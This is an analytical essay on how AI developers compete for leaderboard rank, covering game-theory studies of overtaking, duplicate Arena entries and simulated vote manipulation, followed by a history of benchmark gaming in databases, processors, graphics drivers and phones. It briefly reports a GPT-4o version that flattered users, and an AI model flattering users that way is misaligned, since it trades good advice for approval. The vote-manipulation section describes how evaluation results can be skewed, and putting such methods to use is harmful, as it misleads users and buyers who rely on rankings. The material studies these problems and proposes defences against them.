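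These users also complained that GPT-5 was slower, gave shorter answers and allowed fewer prompts, so their objections don't show simply that they wanted flattery. The system that chose between fast and careful versions had broken on launch, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who had built a routine around GPT-4o had good reason to object to losing it overnight, whatever its tone. And wanting a friendly assistant isn't a mistake that developers need to correct, as long as the friendliness doesn't come with worse advice.

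A model can be warm without agreeing with everything users say, but users can reward either one with the same vote. After an April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users too much, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It would learn more about that by asking people a week later whether the advice had worked than by counting return visits, because users had also come back more often to the flattering version.

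## What does game theory predict when developers compete for rank?

A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. If an update raises a model's score from 80 to 82, its users benefit regardless of how other models score, but its developer moves up the ranking only if a rival scored between 80 and 82. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky made this point about benchmarks in 2020, as Donahue and Raghavan (2026) recount in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*.

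When scores are close together, a small gain can move a model up many places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026, Arena's top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. If customers and investors respond to rank rather than score, a tiny lead can be worth a lot of money.

Game theory studies choices like these, where each player's result depends on what the others do. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to come first, but they assumed that its rivals did nothing, whereas rivals in a game respond.

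### When is it worth overtaking a rival?

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study developers whose models are finished except for some last training aimed at a benchmark. Each developer's payoff is:

payoff = reward for the rank it reaches − cost of the extra training

The developers know how capable one another's models are, but the benchmark's operator doesn't. Extra training raises the score by less and less, and the stronger model needs less training to reach any given score.

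Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 79, each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million more than second. B's developer can take the lead for a little over $1 million, so it does. A's developer then pays to retake the lead, and the two keep outbidding each other until B would have to pass 89, which would cost more than the prize. B's developer stops spending, and B drops back to 79. A's developer is now paying $9 million to stay ahead of a model that scores 79, so it stops too. B's developer can then take the lead again for a little over $1 million, so no pair of budgets is stable.

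If overtaking had cost more than $10 million from the start, neither developer would have tried it, and the better model would have stayed in first place. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that in any stable outcome, no developer does extra training and the ranking reflects true capability. If even one step up the ranking is worth more than it costs, there is no stable outcome.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. That follows only if the rewards are large enough, and the researchers didn't measure the rewards. The proof also covers only developers who choose a fixed amount of training. If developers varied the amount unpredictably, there might be a stable pattern in which the weaker model sometimes ranked first.

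The game-theoretic model predicts that developers will train hardest for a benchmark when scores are close together, because overtaking a rival then takes little improvement. Scores are close on tests that nearly every AI model passes or nearly every one fails. Competition also depends on which ranks are rewarded. If only first place is rewarded, it should be most intense at the top, but if buyers try the first four models on a list, it should be most intense between fourth and fifth place.

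Chen and colleagues propose train-before-test, in which the operator gives every model the same practice before testing it, leaving less room for easy gains. They tried this with five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the practice, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After every model had practiced for 3,000 steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The researchers got that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps they ran, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Five sizes of one model are also easier to tell apart than the best models of rival companies.

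Qiu, Yu and Xu reach nearly the opposite conclusion about large prizes in *Performance Manipulation* (2026). Contestants in their model divide their effort between creative work and routine ways of raising a score. Competition leads the weaker contestants to put too much effort into the routine methods, and a more top-heavy prize reduces this by making creative work worthwhile. The two models disagree because Chen and colleagues treat capability as fixed, so in their model a bigger prize can only lead to more training for the test. A developer a year away from its next release can also spend money on building a better model.

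Qiu and colleagues checked their model against nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle's machine learning competitions. Stronger contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine ones. This supports the model's division of effort into two kinds, though the evidence comes from people in contests, not AI companies.

### Entering the same model twice

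A developer can also improve its chances without any training. Hays and colleagues analyse what happens when developers enter copies or near-copies of a model in a ranking like Arena's. In their analysis, all the entries are public, unlike the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues found one company had tested privately. A developer earns a reward whenever one of its models comes first on a list it cares about. There may be separate lists for, say, all models, open-weight models and cheap models, which helps explain why companies enter models that have no chance of leading the main table.

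If two developers have equally good models and each score includes some luck, each developer has a 1/2 chance of coming first. If developer A enters a second copy of its model, A owns two of the three equally good entries, so its chance rises to 2/3. The next table extends the example to unequal models, assuming that luck moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| A's model compared with B's | A's chance of first place with one entry | With two entries |
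|---|---|---|
| 20 points worse | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 points worse | 24% | 37% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 5 points better | 76% | 89% |

A copy helps most in a close race. If the models are equal and B's developer also enters a copy, each company's chance of finishing first returns to 1/2. Each still has a reason to enter one, because it adds 1/6 to the developer's chance whether or not its rival does the same. If first place is worth $12 million, both will pay up to $2 million for an extra entry, even though neither ends up better off. The ranking also becomes less accurate, because spreading the same number of votes over four entries instead of two increases the chance error in each score by about 40%.

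If one of *n* equally good developers submits *k* entries and the others submit one each, it comes first with probability k/(k + n − 1). Against nine rivals, submitting five entries instead of one raises its chance from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%.

Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. A copy also has a "new competitor" effect, because competing with every other model changes their scores, which may help or hurt its developer. They prove that with enough models and enough votes for each pair, the lottery ticket effect outweighs the new competitor effect, provided the developer has a real chance of both winning and losing. They assume that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the problem comes from luck alone, not from a badly chosen formula.

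In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, adding one copy of a model moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were largest in tables such as coding and expert prompts, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller in the main text table. The very best models gained almost nothing. These results fit awkwardly with a theory in which only first place benefits a developer, since under that theory a rise from 40th to 33rd does not help unless it puts the model first in some narrower list.

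### You rank, we rank

Hays and colleagues' remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The site then calculates scores as usual. If a model outscores another that its developer ranked higher, the site lowers the first model's score to match the second's.

Cohere's two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, show how this would work. If Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, both would have kept their scores. If it had ranked the other first, both would have received 1052. Cohere couldn't have known which copy would be lucky, so on average its best score would have been no higher than with a single entry. The site wouldn't need to detect copies, which helps because it can't inspect closed models.

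The guarantee is approximate and requires many models and votes. In the simulations, copies then gained almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by about two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models.

Developers may have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's closed model is slightly better than its open one, but only the open one can top a list. If the company ranks the closed model first and that model scores poorly by chance, the correction will lower the open model's score too, so the company may prefer to rank the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each list removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in different orders on different lists. Another version of the correction ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough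 votes to separate two models.

None of these versions stops a developer from entering copies one after another. The developer can wait for each copy's score, then enter a new copy and rank it above the rest, repeating this until one scores well by chance. To prevent this, a site would have to restrict when developers may add models or change their rankings.

### Will models become more alike?

Developers also have to decide which capabilities to invest in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models companies that try to win as many comparisons as possible by dividing their investment among capabilities such as coding and writing. If the companies are equally good at turning money into each capability, they can settle on identical models. If each has a different strength, they may specialise.

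In one of their examples, two capabilities count equally, and each developer is four times as productive as its rival at one of them. Each spends all its money on its own strength. Spending a little more there would raise its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost of a unit, while spending on its weakness would raise it by only 1/36 per unit. If both developers were equally productive at everything, spending on the neglected capability would return 1/9 per unit, so both would invest in both capabilities and end up with the same mix.

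How a ranking combines its results can also push developers toward similar models. Donahue and Raghavan consider users who can choose a different model for each task but sometimes choose badly. Suppose an existing model is worth 5 points to users on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points of quality to divide between the tasks. Users choose according to a Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in quality as the exponent. The table compares splitting the points evenly with putting them all into one task, and its last two columns are calculated from that formula.

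| New model's quality on the two tasks | Its average win rate | Its weighted win rate, both tasks | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

A developer paid by win rate splits its effort evenly. Putting all 12 points into one task would raise its win rate there from 73% to almost 100%, but cut it on the other task from 73% to about 1%. Users would be much better off with a specialist, since they could keep using the old model for the other task. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a "weighted" win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick a model by the value it gives them. Under that rule, the specialist scores higher. (A weaker newcomer with only 8 points would specialise anyway, winning 48% of the time instead of 27%.)

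The effect was less dramatic in the researchers' test on data from MT-Bench-101, which covers 13 conversational tasks. No model could score above 10 on a task, and the new model had 120 points to divide among the tasks. Under the ordinary win rate, it scored at least 6 on every task. Under the weighted win rate, it scored 10 on twelve tasks and zero on the thirteenth. The weighted rule also requires users to judge how good an answer is, and rankings use votes partly because people are bad at that.

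Raman and colleagues compared their theory with Arena's scores for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. The models have become much closer in overall performance. From July 2024, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were weak. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next leading model gained about 4.8 points more there. Luck could explain some of this, because an unluckily low score usually rises next time, but correcting for that hardly changed the estimate.

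The models did not all develop the same strengths. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, the researchers found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently above expectation in creative writing, and Anthropic was consistently below it in the English category. We would expect fewer than one such combination if each quarter were an independent coin toss, but the quarters aren't independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same for several of them.

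These patterns fit the theory but don't show that rankings caused them, and Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. A company unaware of Arena would still fix its model's worst weaknesses first and copy its rivals' published methods. The stable outcomes that Raman and colleagues found also depend on rewarding developers for their win rate, which rises gradually with quality. When they let a tiny lead decide almost every comparison, the stable outcome disappeared, much as it does for Chen and colleagues.

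### Manipulating the votes

People can also change a ranking without changing any model. Developers have a motive to do so, as do traders who have bet on the result in a prediction market. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulates three methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, visitors vote to help a favoured model instead of choosing the better answer. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models that hurt the favoured model's rivals more than they hurt the favoured model. In strategic prompting, visitors vote honestly but keep asking for things the favoured model does well.

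| Method | Largest rise in rank | Do voters have to identify the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 20 places | Yes |
| Nomination | 15 places | No |
| Prompting | 15 places | No |
| Nomination and prompting together | 45 places | No |

Most models moved much less. Nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places, and the combined method raised only nine models by more than ten places. Models just below first place were the hardest to move with dishonest votes. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, a tenth of the data, but fewer than 2,000 votes were enough to raise a model two or three places.

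The effort required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Two percent of the 9.2 million votes on Arena's main text table would be about 185,000. A new model's score is probably easier to move because it depends on fewer votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes in November 2026, and turning about 43 of them from losses into wins would have added roughly 7 points, as much as its lead over second place.

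The strategic voting results assume that voters can identify the anonymous models. In separate tests, Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with over 80% precision but closed ones only about 40–50% of the time, so dishonest votes would often affect the wrong model. For ethical reasons, they did not try any of this on a live ranking. Arena's live ranking also filters out answers that name the model and checks for automated voters.

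Nomination works better in these simulations than Hays and colleagues' theory might suggest. If voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a new competitor would hardly affect the others' scores once there were enough votes. Real models have uneven strengths, so their scores depend on which opponents they face. Adding or removing one company's models shifted some of the others by up to four places, although part of that shift also appeared when the same number of votes was removed at random. You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't help here, because a developer could rank its favoured model first and that model would keep its score.

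Fleisig and colleagues suggest a defence for each method. Against nomination, a site can limit similar entries or give more weight to wins by strong models. This weighting cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Against strategic prompting, a site can group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. Against dishonest voting, it can verify voters' identities, look for people whose votes always help the same model, and stop visitors from viewing many contests without voting. Verification would probably drive away some honest visitors, and with fewer votes the scores would depend more on luck.

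### Which predictions could be checked?

Rewards are probably much less concentrated on first place than the simplest game-theory models assume. Raman and colleagues matched Arena's scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which software can use many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic, even though a model 150 points behind would win only about 30% of votes against the leader. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so if first place mattered greatly to buyers, the effect should be visible in this traffic. But even a small share of the market can be worth competing for.

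Developers also don't know their rivals' costs or the quality of unreleased models. A company that expects a rival to release a strong model next week may train harder for a benchmark, or decide that first place isn't worth the money. Chen and colleagues leave the study of this uncertainty for later work.

Most of the game-theory models also assume a single ranking or a fixed set of lists, while real companies can choose which result to advertise. A developer that is losing on one list can look for another, which may weaken the incentive to overtake and leave more room for specialists. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes building some of this variety into one ranking, so that the top places don't leave out a model that a large enough group of users prefers to every model included. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates six developers with an evaluator, the press, a regulator,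 funders and 51 groups of consumers. It presents its results as hypotheses, because the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction is partly built into the simulation.

Anyone with access to Arena's tables could check the prediction about copies. If it holds, near-identical entries will be most common in tables with few votes per pair and will come mainly from developers with a realistic chance of winning. The count would have to exclude versions that customers want, such as faster or cheaper ones.

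Testing the prediction about overtaking requires new questions, like those researchers wrote to check scores on GSM8K. If developers train hardest for a benchmark when a small gain would change their rank, the scores of models released into a close race should drop more on the new questions than the scores of models that were far ahead or far behind.

A change in a ranking's weights would be a better test of whether rank affects training. Artificial Analysis added new tests to its index on 27 October 2026, which made those tests more valuable to any developer that wanted a high place. If rank affects training, models trained after that date should improve more on those tests than on equally difficult tests of similar skills that no major index counts. A developer that cared only about building better models would have little reason to favour the tests in the index, unless Artificial Analysis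 had picked the ones that matter most to customers.

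## What happened when database and hardware makers fought over benchmarks?

Makers of databases, chips and phones tuned their products for benchmarks decades before AI developers did. Outsiders could often find the trick in the product itself, by renaming a program or comparing two versions of a compiler. It is therefore easier to tell what a company did and how much it gained in these cases than with AI models.

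### The debit-credit test

In the early 1970s, a large bank wanted a computer system for 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts. It asked for 100 transactions a second, with 95% finished in less than one second. In *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, DeWitt and Levine describe how the database researcher Jim Gray turned this request into a benchmark. Each transaction is a deposit or withdrawal. The system changes the customer's balance, adds a line to a history file, and updates the teller and branch records.

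Gray published the test in the trade magazine Datamation on 1 April 1985 under the name "Anon et al.", partly to protect co-authors who had supplied results. He also used nicknames for the products. The fastest, "Lean and Mean", handled 400 transactions a second and cost $16 million, or $40,000 per transaction per second. The slowest, "Funny", handled one transaction a second and cost $400,000.

Two of Gray's rules made cheating harder. The database had to grow with the claimed speed, so a vendor claiming 1,000 transactions a second needed 100 million accounts. Otherwise, the vendor could have avoided disk delays by using a database small enough to fit in memory. Vendors also had to publish the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance.

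Nobody enforced these rules. According to Shanley's *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998), vendors often deleted key requirements to improve their results. Many used TP1, a looser version of the test that greatly reduced the system's work by leaving out the network and the people at the terminals. The official rules that came later required a system to serve ten terminals for every transaction per second, so a score of 100 meant handling 1,000 terminals, each sending a transaction about every ten seconds. A system running TP1 only had to work through a batch of transactions. Customers and the press stopped believing the numbers, which hurt honest vendors as well.

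On 10 August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989. It was easier than Gray's test in some ways, since only 90% of transactions had to finish within the time limit, which was two seconds instead of one. But it added tests of whether the system kept its data correct and safe, and vendors had to publish a full report of how they had run the benchmark.

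The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions a second. The highest ever recorded was 3,692, about 112 times as many. Shanley, writing for the TPC, thought real performance had not improved that much. Computers and software had improved, but the first systems tested were also badly tuned, and vendors learned from one another how best to run the test.

Some of what the companies did to raise their scores also helped customers. Sybase, a database company, let programmers store a whole transaction inside the database, which replaced four exchanges of messages with one. Its competitors had to copy the feature to catch up. The TPC's tests of whether data survived a crash uncovered many bugs, even in mature products.

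DeWitt and Levine write that the main vendors spent ten years concentrating on TPC-A and the simpler TPC-B, and mostly neglected what neither benchmark measured, complex questions about large amounts of data, such as how sales differ by region and season. They call progress in planning how to answer such questions "essentially non-existent" in those years. Teradata, which specialized in these questions, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses. Both men worked at Microsoft when they wrote this, and they had no control group of vendors without a benchmark. But Teradata's success suggests that customers wanted the work the main vendors neglected.

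### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database just to inflate its TPC-A results. A database normally saves the old value of everything it changes, so that it can undo a transaction that fails halfway and show other users consistent data in the meantime. With the option on, Oracle's database held the changes in memory until the transaction was complete and saved no old values. This was faster, but it suited only short transactions that never needed to read back their own changes. The debit-credit transaction met both conditions, since it changes three records once each and adds a fourth.

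Standish argued that the option was a "benchmark special" because a typical customer wouldn't use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, and that the specification did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point. The rules required vendors to test software that customers could buy, and the option was for sale.

The TPC never decided whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. In September 1993 it closed the loophole with Clause 0.2, which prohibits anything whose "primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which has no corresponding real-world use. The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October.

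The affair also changed how the TPC checked results. Until then, a rival could challenge a result only after the vendor had published it, by which time the advertisements had run. From late 1993, an auditor certified by the TPC had to approve each result before the vendor could publish it.

### Answers worked out in advance

Clause 0.2 was harder to apply when a feature both raised scores and was useful. In April 1994 the TPC released TPC-D, a test made up of 17 complex questions, or queries, of a kind vendors had been neglecting. Vendors knew the queries beforehand, so they could have the database prepare summaries that held most of the answers, such as a table of total sales for each region and year. When a query arrived, the software detected that a summary covered it and looked up the answer there instead of reading millions of rows.

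Nambiar and Poess explain in *The Making of TPC-DS* that this raised the score out of proportion to the time saved. One of the test's main measures used the geometric mean of the times for 17 queries and two updates. A geometric mean multiplies the 19 times together and takes the 19th root, so making any one step 1,000 times faster has the same effect, however long the step took before. If every step takes 100 seconds and a summary cuts one query to a tenth of a second, the geometric mean falls by about 30%, while the total time falls by about 5%.

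| Queries answered from summaries | Total time for all 19 steps | Score compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 seconds | 1 |
| 1 | 1,800 seconds | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 901 seconds | 38 times |

With ten summaries, the whole job takes a little under half as long, but the score is 38 times as high.

The TPC decided that TPC-D was effectively broken and split it into two benchmarks in April 1999. TPC-H does not let vendors use knowledge of the queries to prepare the database. TPC-R allowed this, as a company does it when it runs the same reports every week. Vendors showed little interest in TPC-R, perhaps because there was not much left to compete over once everyone could prepare the answers. The TPC retired it in January 2006.

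Some users saw the summaries as a repeat of the earlier scandal. In 1998, one complained in an Oracle newsgroup that Oracle had "done it again" (quoted in Bucko, 1998). The comparison looks weaker now, because prepared summaries became a normal feature of databases. The TPC allowed them for part of its next benchmark, TPC-DS, which has 99 queries on the records of an imaginary retailer. Vendors may build elaborate summaries for catalogue sales but not for sales in shops or on the web. The same technique can therefore be legitimate for one kind of work and misleading for another.

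### Licences that forbid testing

Customers who repeated these tests never got the vendors' results, because the vendors either had used special versions of their products or were better at tuning them. Gray joked in 1991 that a salesperson's figure was a guarantee that the product would never go faster. Independent testers could rarely publish their results, because most database licences forbade it.

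In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill tested several databases and found that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt later told eWeek that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, had phoned his department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university did not fire him. Oracle then added a term to its licence that banned users from publishing benchmark results, and most of its competitors did the same, though IBM never did. Such a term is now called a "DeWitt clause".

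DeWitt was a party to the quarrel, and Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* repeats some of the story as hearsay. The clauses are easier to verify. Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes one from Microsoft's SQL Server licence that requires users to get Microsoft's written approval before disclosing any benchmark result. Bray (2003) describes reading a good performance analysis that its author couldn't publish because it included Microsoft software with a similar clause.

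Wheeler argues in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* that many researchers don't start such a study because they expect the vendor to block it. In 2003, a New York court barred Network Associates, a maker of antivirus software, from using a clause of this kind, but mainly because its wording misled customers about their rights, so other vendors kept their clauses. One defence of the clauses is that a careless or hostile tester can make a good database look slow by choosing poor settings. Snowflake made a similar complaint in 2021.

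### Databricks against Snowflake

Databricks and Snowflake both sell software for analysing large amounts of data. In late 2021, investors valued Databricks at $38 billion and Snowflake at $107 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021). On 2 November, Databricks announced a world record on the TPC-DS benchmark with 100 terabytes of data. Its system was 2.2 times as fast as the previous record holder, a system from Alibaba.

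There is little reason to doubt the record, because Databricks (2021) filed a full report with the TPC and a certified auditor, Francois Raab, had checked it. The report gives a score of 32,941,245 on a system of 256 servers costing $5,190,345 over three years.

Databricks also publicized a comparison with Snowflake that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had run and the TPC had not audited. Datanami's *Databricks Lakehouse Takes the Lead in New Data Warehousing Benchmarks* (2021) reported that Databricks was 2.7 times as fast and more than ten times cheaper. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks’ Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* gives the price advantage as 7.4 or 12 times. Announcing the unaudited result alongside the audited one made it seem somewhat more credible.

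Snowflake's founders answered ten days later in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). They had run the 99 queries themselves and gotten very different figures for their own product.

| One run of the 99 queries | According to Databricks | According to Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Snowflake | more than 7,520 seconds | 3,760 seconds |
| Cost on Snowflake | $1,791 | $267 |
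| Cost on Databricks | about $242 | $275 |

(Two entries in the Databricks column are calculated. Snowflake described its own time as less than half of what Databricks had reported, and $242 is $1,791 divided by 7.4.)

Snowflake charged $256 an hour, so its 3,760-second run (1.04 hours) cost $267. Databricks's figure for Snowflake's cost was 6.7 times as high. The difference in running time accounts for a factor of a little more than two, so Databricks must have assumed an hourly price about three times as high. Snowflake had used its Standard edition, saying that the test needed no Enterprise features.

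Snowflake's figures have weaknesses too. An official TPC-DS result also covers loading the data, running several streams of queries at once, and adding and deleting records, as The Stack explains. Snowflake ran a single stream on a copy of the data that it had prepared for its customers. It reported the better of two runs, and thought that doing so improved the time by about 5%. It acknowledged that the result was not comparable with official ones. Databricks replied on 15 November that the queries took much longer on Snowflake when Databricks loaded the official data itself.

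Each company tested its own product under conditions it had picked, or a rival's product that it had no reason to tune well. An audited run on Snowflake would have settled most of the argument, but Snowflake declined to take part because it thought such tests distracted engineers from customers' real work. Its founders had fought in the benchmark wars twenty years earlier and remembered adding settings that improved a test result by a fraction of a percent but did nothing for customers, or made things worse for them.

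The quarrel loosened some licences. On 8 November, Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) dropped the company's ban on published tests. The new terms let anyone publish results, but a competitor that does so must let Databricks publish results for the competitor's product. The database blog Small Datum (2021) called this the "DeWitt Embrace Clause" and expressed hope that it would spread. Snowflake changed its terms the same week. The blog also wrote approvingly that anyone could now repeat Snowflake's test for about $300.

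The dispute continued in June 2022, when Databricks' chief executive claimed a 30-fold advantage over Snowflake in price and performance, based on another unpublished TPC-DS test, according to BigDATAwire's *Databricks Claims 30x Advantage in the Lakehouse, But Does It Hold Water?* (2022). Snowflake had promised in 2021 not to publish synthetic industry benchmarks, but it published some after Databricks listed Snowflake's product as having failed one size of TPC-H. In *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters*, Snowflake reported finishing that size in 28.2 seconds, against 71 for the Databricks product.

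### The program with one important line

In 1988, processor makers founded their own benchmark organization, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs. A computer's overall score was the geometric mean of its speeds on these programs, each relative to the speed of an older machine.

One of the ten programs, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 grids of numbers, and it spent about 99% of its time on a single line of code. Each grid took up 720,000 bytes. A fast computer of the time might have only 64 kilobytes of cache, the small, quick memory beside the processor, so it had to fetch the same numbers repeatedly from slow main memory.

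Compiler writers found a way around this. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor, and it may reorder the work as long as the answer stays correct. The new compilers cut each grid into small blocks. Three blocks of 50 by 50 numbers take 60,000 bytes, which fits in the cache, so the processor can finish all the work on them before fetching the next ones. This way, it loads each number about six times instead of up to 300.

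On one IBM workstation, the Powerstation 550, a new compiler made matrix300 run more than nine times as fast. The overall score was the geometric mean of ten programs, including matrix300, so this speedup alone multiplied the score by 9^(1/10), an increase of about 25%. Customers whose programs didn't multiply large matrices got none of the speedup.

Vendors published their results for each program, so everyone could see that one score was far higher than the other nine. IBM hadn't cheated, since working in blocks is a standard technique in scientific computing, and engineers who multiply large matrices welcomed it. But matrix300 now measured whether a compiler used this technique, and SPEC dropped the program when it replaced the suite in 1992.

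### Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC objected to an optimization in Intel's compiler and began adding a note to results for computers with Intel processors. According to the note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from one format to another. SPEC would no longer publish results that used this optimization. ServeTheHome first counted over 2,000 affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number above 2,600.

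Intel had broken rule 1.4 of the SPEC CPU 2017 suites. SPEC (2020) requires that any method of raising performance also help "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". SPEC concedes in the rules that it can be hard to tell a useful optimization from one aimed only at the benchmark. It has no independent auditors and relies on members to review one another's results, which may be one reason so many results that broke the rule passed review.

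ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two results that show the effect. One came from an HPE server with an older Intel chip and the 2022 compiler, the other from a Dell server with a newer, faster chip and a 2023 compiler without the optimization. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* gives estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by 9% or 4%, depending on the measure. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs and the optimization affected only one, xalancbmk, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10) to produce a 9% rise, or about 1.5 times as fast to produce a 4% rise.

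SPEC left the results in its database for historical reference, though some headlines described them as invalidated. By then Intel had removed the optimization from its compiler. ServeTheHome suspected that someone had discovered the problem much earlier and that the notes were added late to clean up the record. The correction came too late for buyers who had compared servers in 2022 and 2023.

SPEC wrote a much more detailed rule for its next suites, SPEC CPU 2026, which it released on 5 May (SPEC, 2026). The rule explicitly bans benchmark specials. A method counts as one if, for example, it is triggered by the name of a SPEC program or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. A vendor can clear a method by showing that it speeds up part of an independently written, real program by more than 1.75%. The vendor must compare the median of ten runs with the method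 on to the median of ten runs with it off. Committee members judge the cases that neither test settles.

A rule against benchmark specials would have allowed working in blocks, because it also speeds up many other programs that multiply matrices. The rule would therefore not have kept matrix300 useful as a benchmark. SPEC needed both to ban overly narrow methods and to replace tests whose programs were too narrow.

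### Graphics drivers that recognized the test

In 2001, graphics card reviewers relied heavily on the shooting game Quake III, comparing cards by how many frames they drew each second. That October, the hardware site HardOCP made a copy of the game with the word "quake" changed to "quack". The two versions were otherwise identical, but ATI's new Radeon 8500 card ran the copy more slowly because its driver, the software that controls the card, checked for the game's name.

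Screenshots from other reviewers showed that when the driver found the name, it used less detailed textures, the images that cover walls and floors, so the surfaces looked blurred. ATI answered that it optimized its drivers for popular games to benefit the people who play them, and it attributed the blurring to a bug. A new driver soon restored the detail with little loss of speed, so ATI had not needed the blurring, and the bug explanation became more believable than it first seemed. Still, reviewers had been comparing ATI's frame rate with that of cards that drew a better picture.

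Nvidia's case, in 2003, involved 3DMark03, a benchmark that shows short, game-like scenes and scores the graphics card. The camera always follows the same path, so anyone who has watched a scene knows which parts of it will never appear on the screen. A version for developers let users stop the camera and turn it. When journalists at ExtremeTech did this with an Nvidia card, pieces of the sky were missing or smeared.

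Futuremark, the Finnish company that made the test, examined the driver and reported eight tricks in May 2003. The driver didn't draw anything outside the camera's usual view and, in places, didn't clear the old picture before drawing the next. It also replaced some of the test's small programs for calculating light and colour with ones that needed less computation. Futuremark then altered 3DMark03 so that the driver could no longer detect it, and the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is the difference as a percentage of the lower score.

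ATI's rival card scored 1.9% lower on the altered test. ATI admitted rearranging some instructions in one scene. It pointed out that this did not affect the picture, and promised to undo it.

Nvidia first suggested that Futuremark had set out to make its products look bad. It complained that it had no say in the test because it had left Futuremark's paid membership programme. Early in June the two companies issued a joint statement in which Futuremark described Nvidia's driver design as "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". The measurements had not changed in the ten days before the statement, and Futuremark did not withdraw its patch. Later that year it published rules that banned drivers from detecting the test, and began approving specific driver versions for official scores.

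### Phones that ran faster during tests

Phone makers adopted the same trick ten years later. In July 2013, after a tip from a user of the Beyond3D forum, the hardware site AnandTech examined a version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 with one of Samsung's own processors. The graphics chip ran at 532 megahertz in certain benchmark apps but was limited to 480 in games. The phone even treated two versions of the same benchmark differently, because it recognized only the older one. It also held its main processor at top speed as soon as a recognized test opened. AnandTech found a list of the favoured apps in the phone's software, along with the label "BenchmarkBooster".

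The higher setting raised scores on graphics tests by up to 11%. Samsung denied that it had meant to raise benchmark scores. It said that it lowered the limit in some games to prevent overloading, and that a few of its own apps, such as the camera and the video player, could also use the higher speed. The chip was capable of that speed, but an owner playing a demanding game still couldn't get it.

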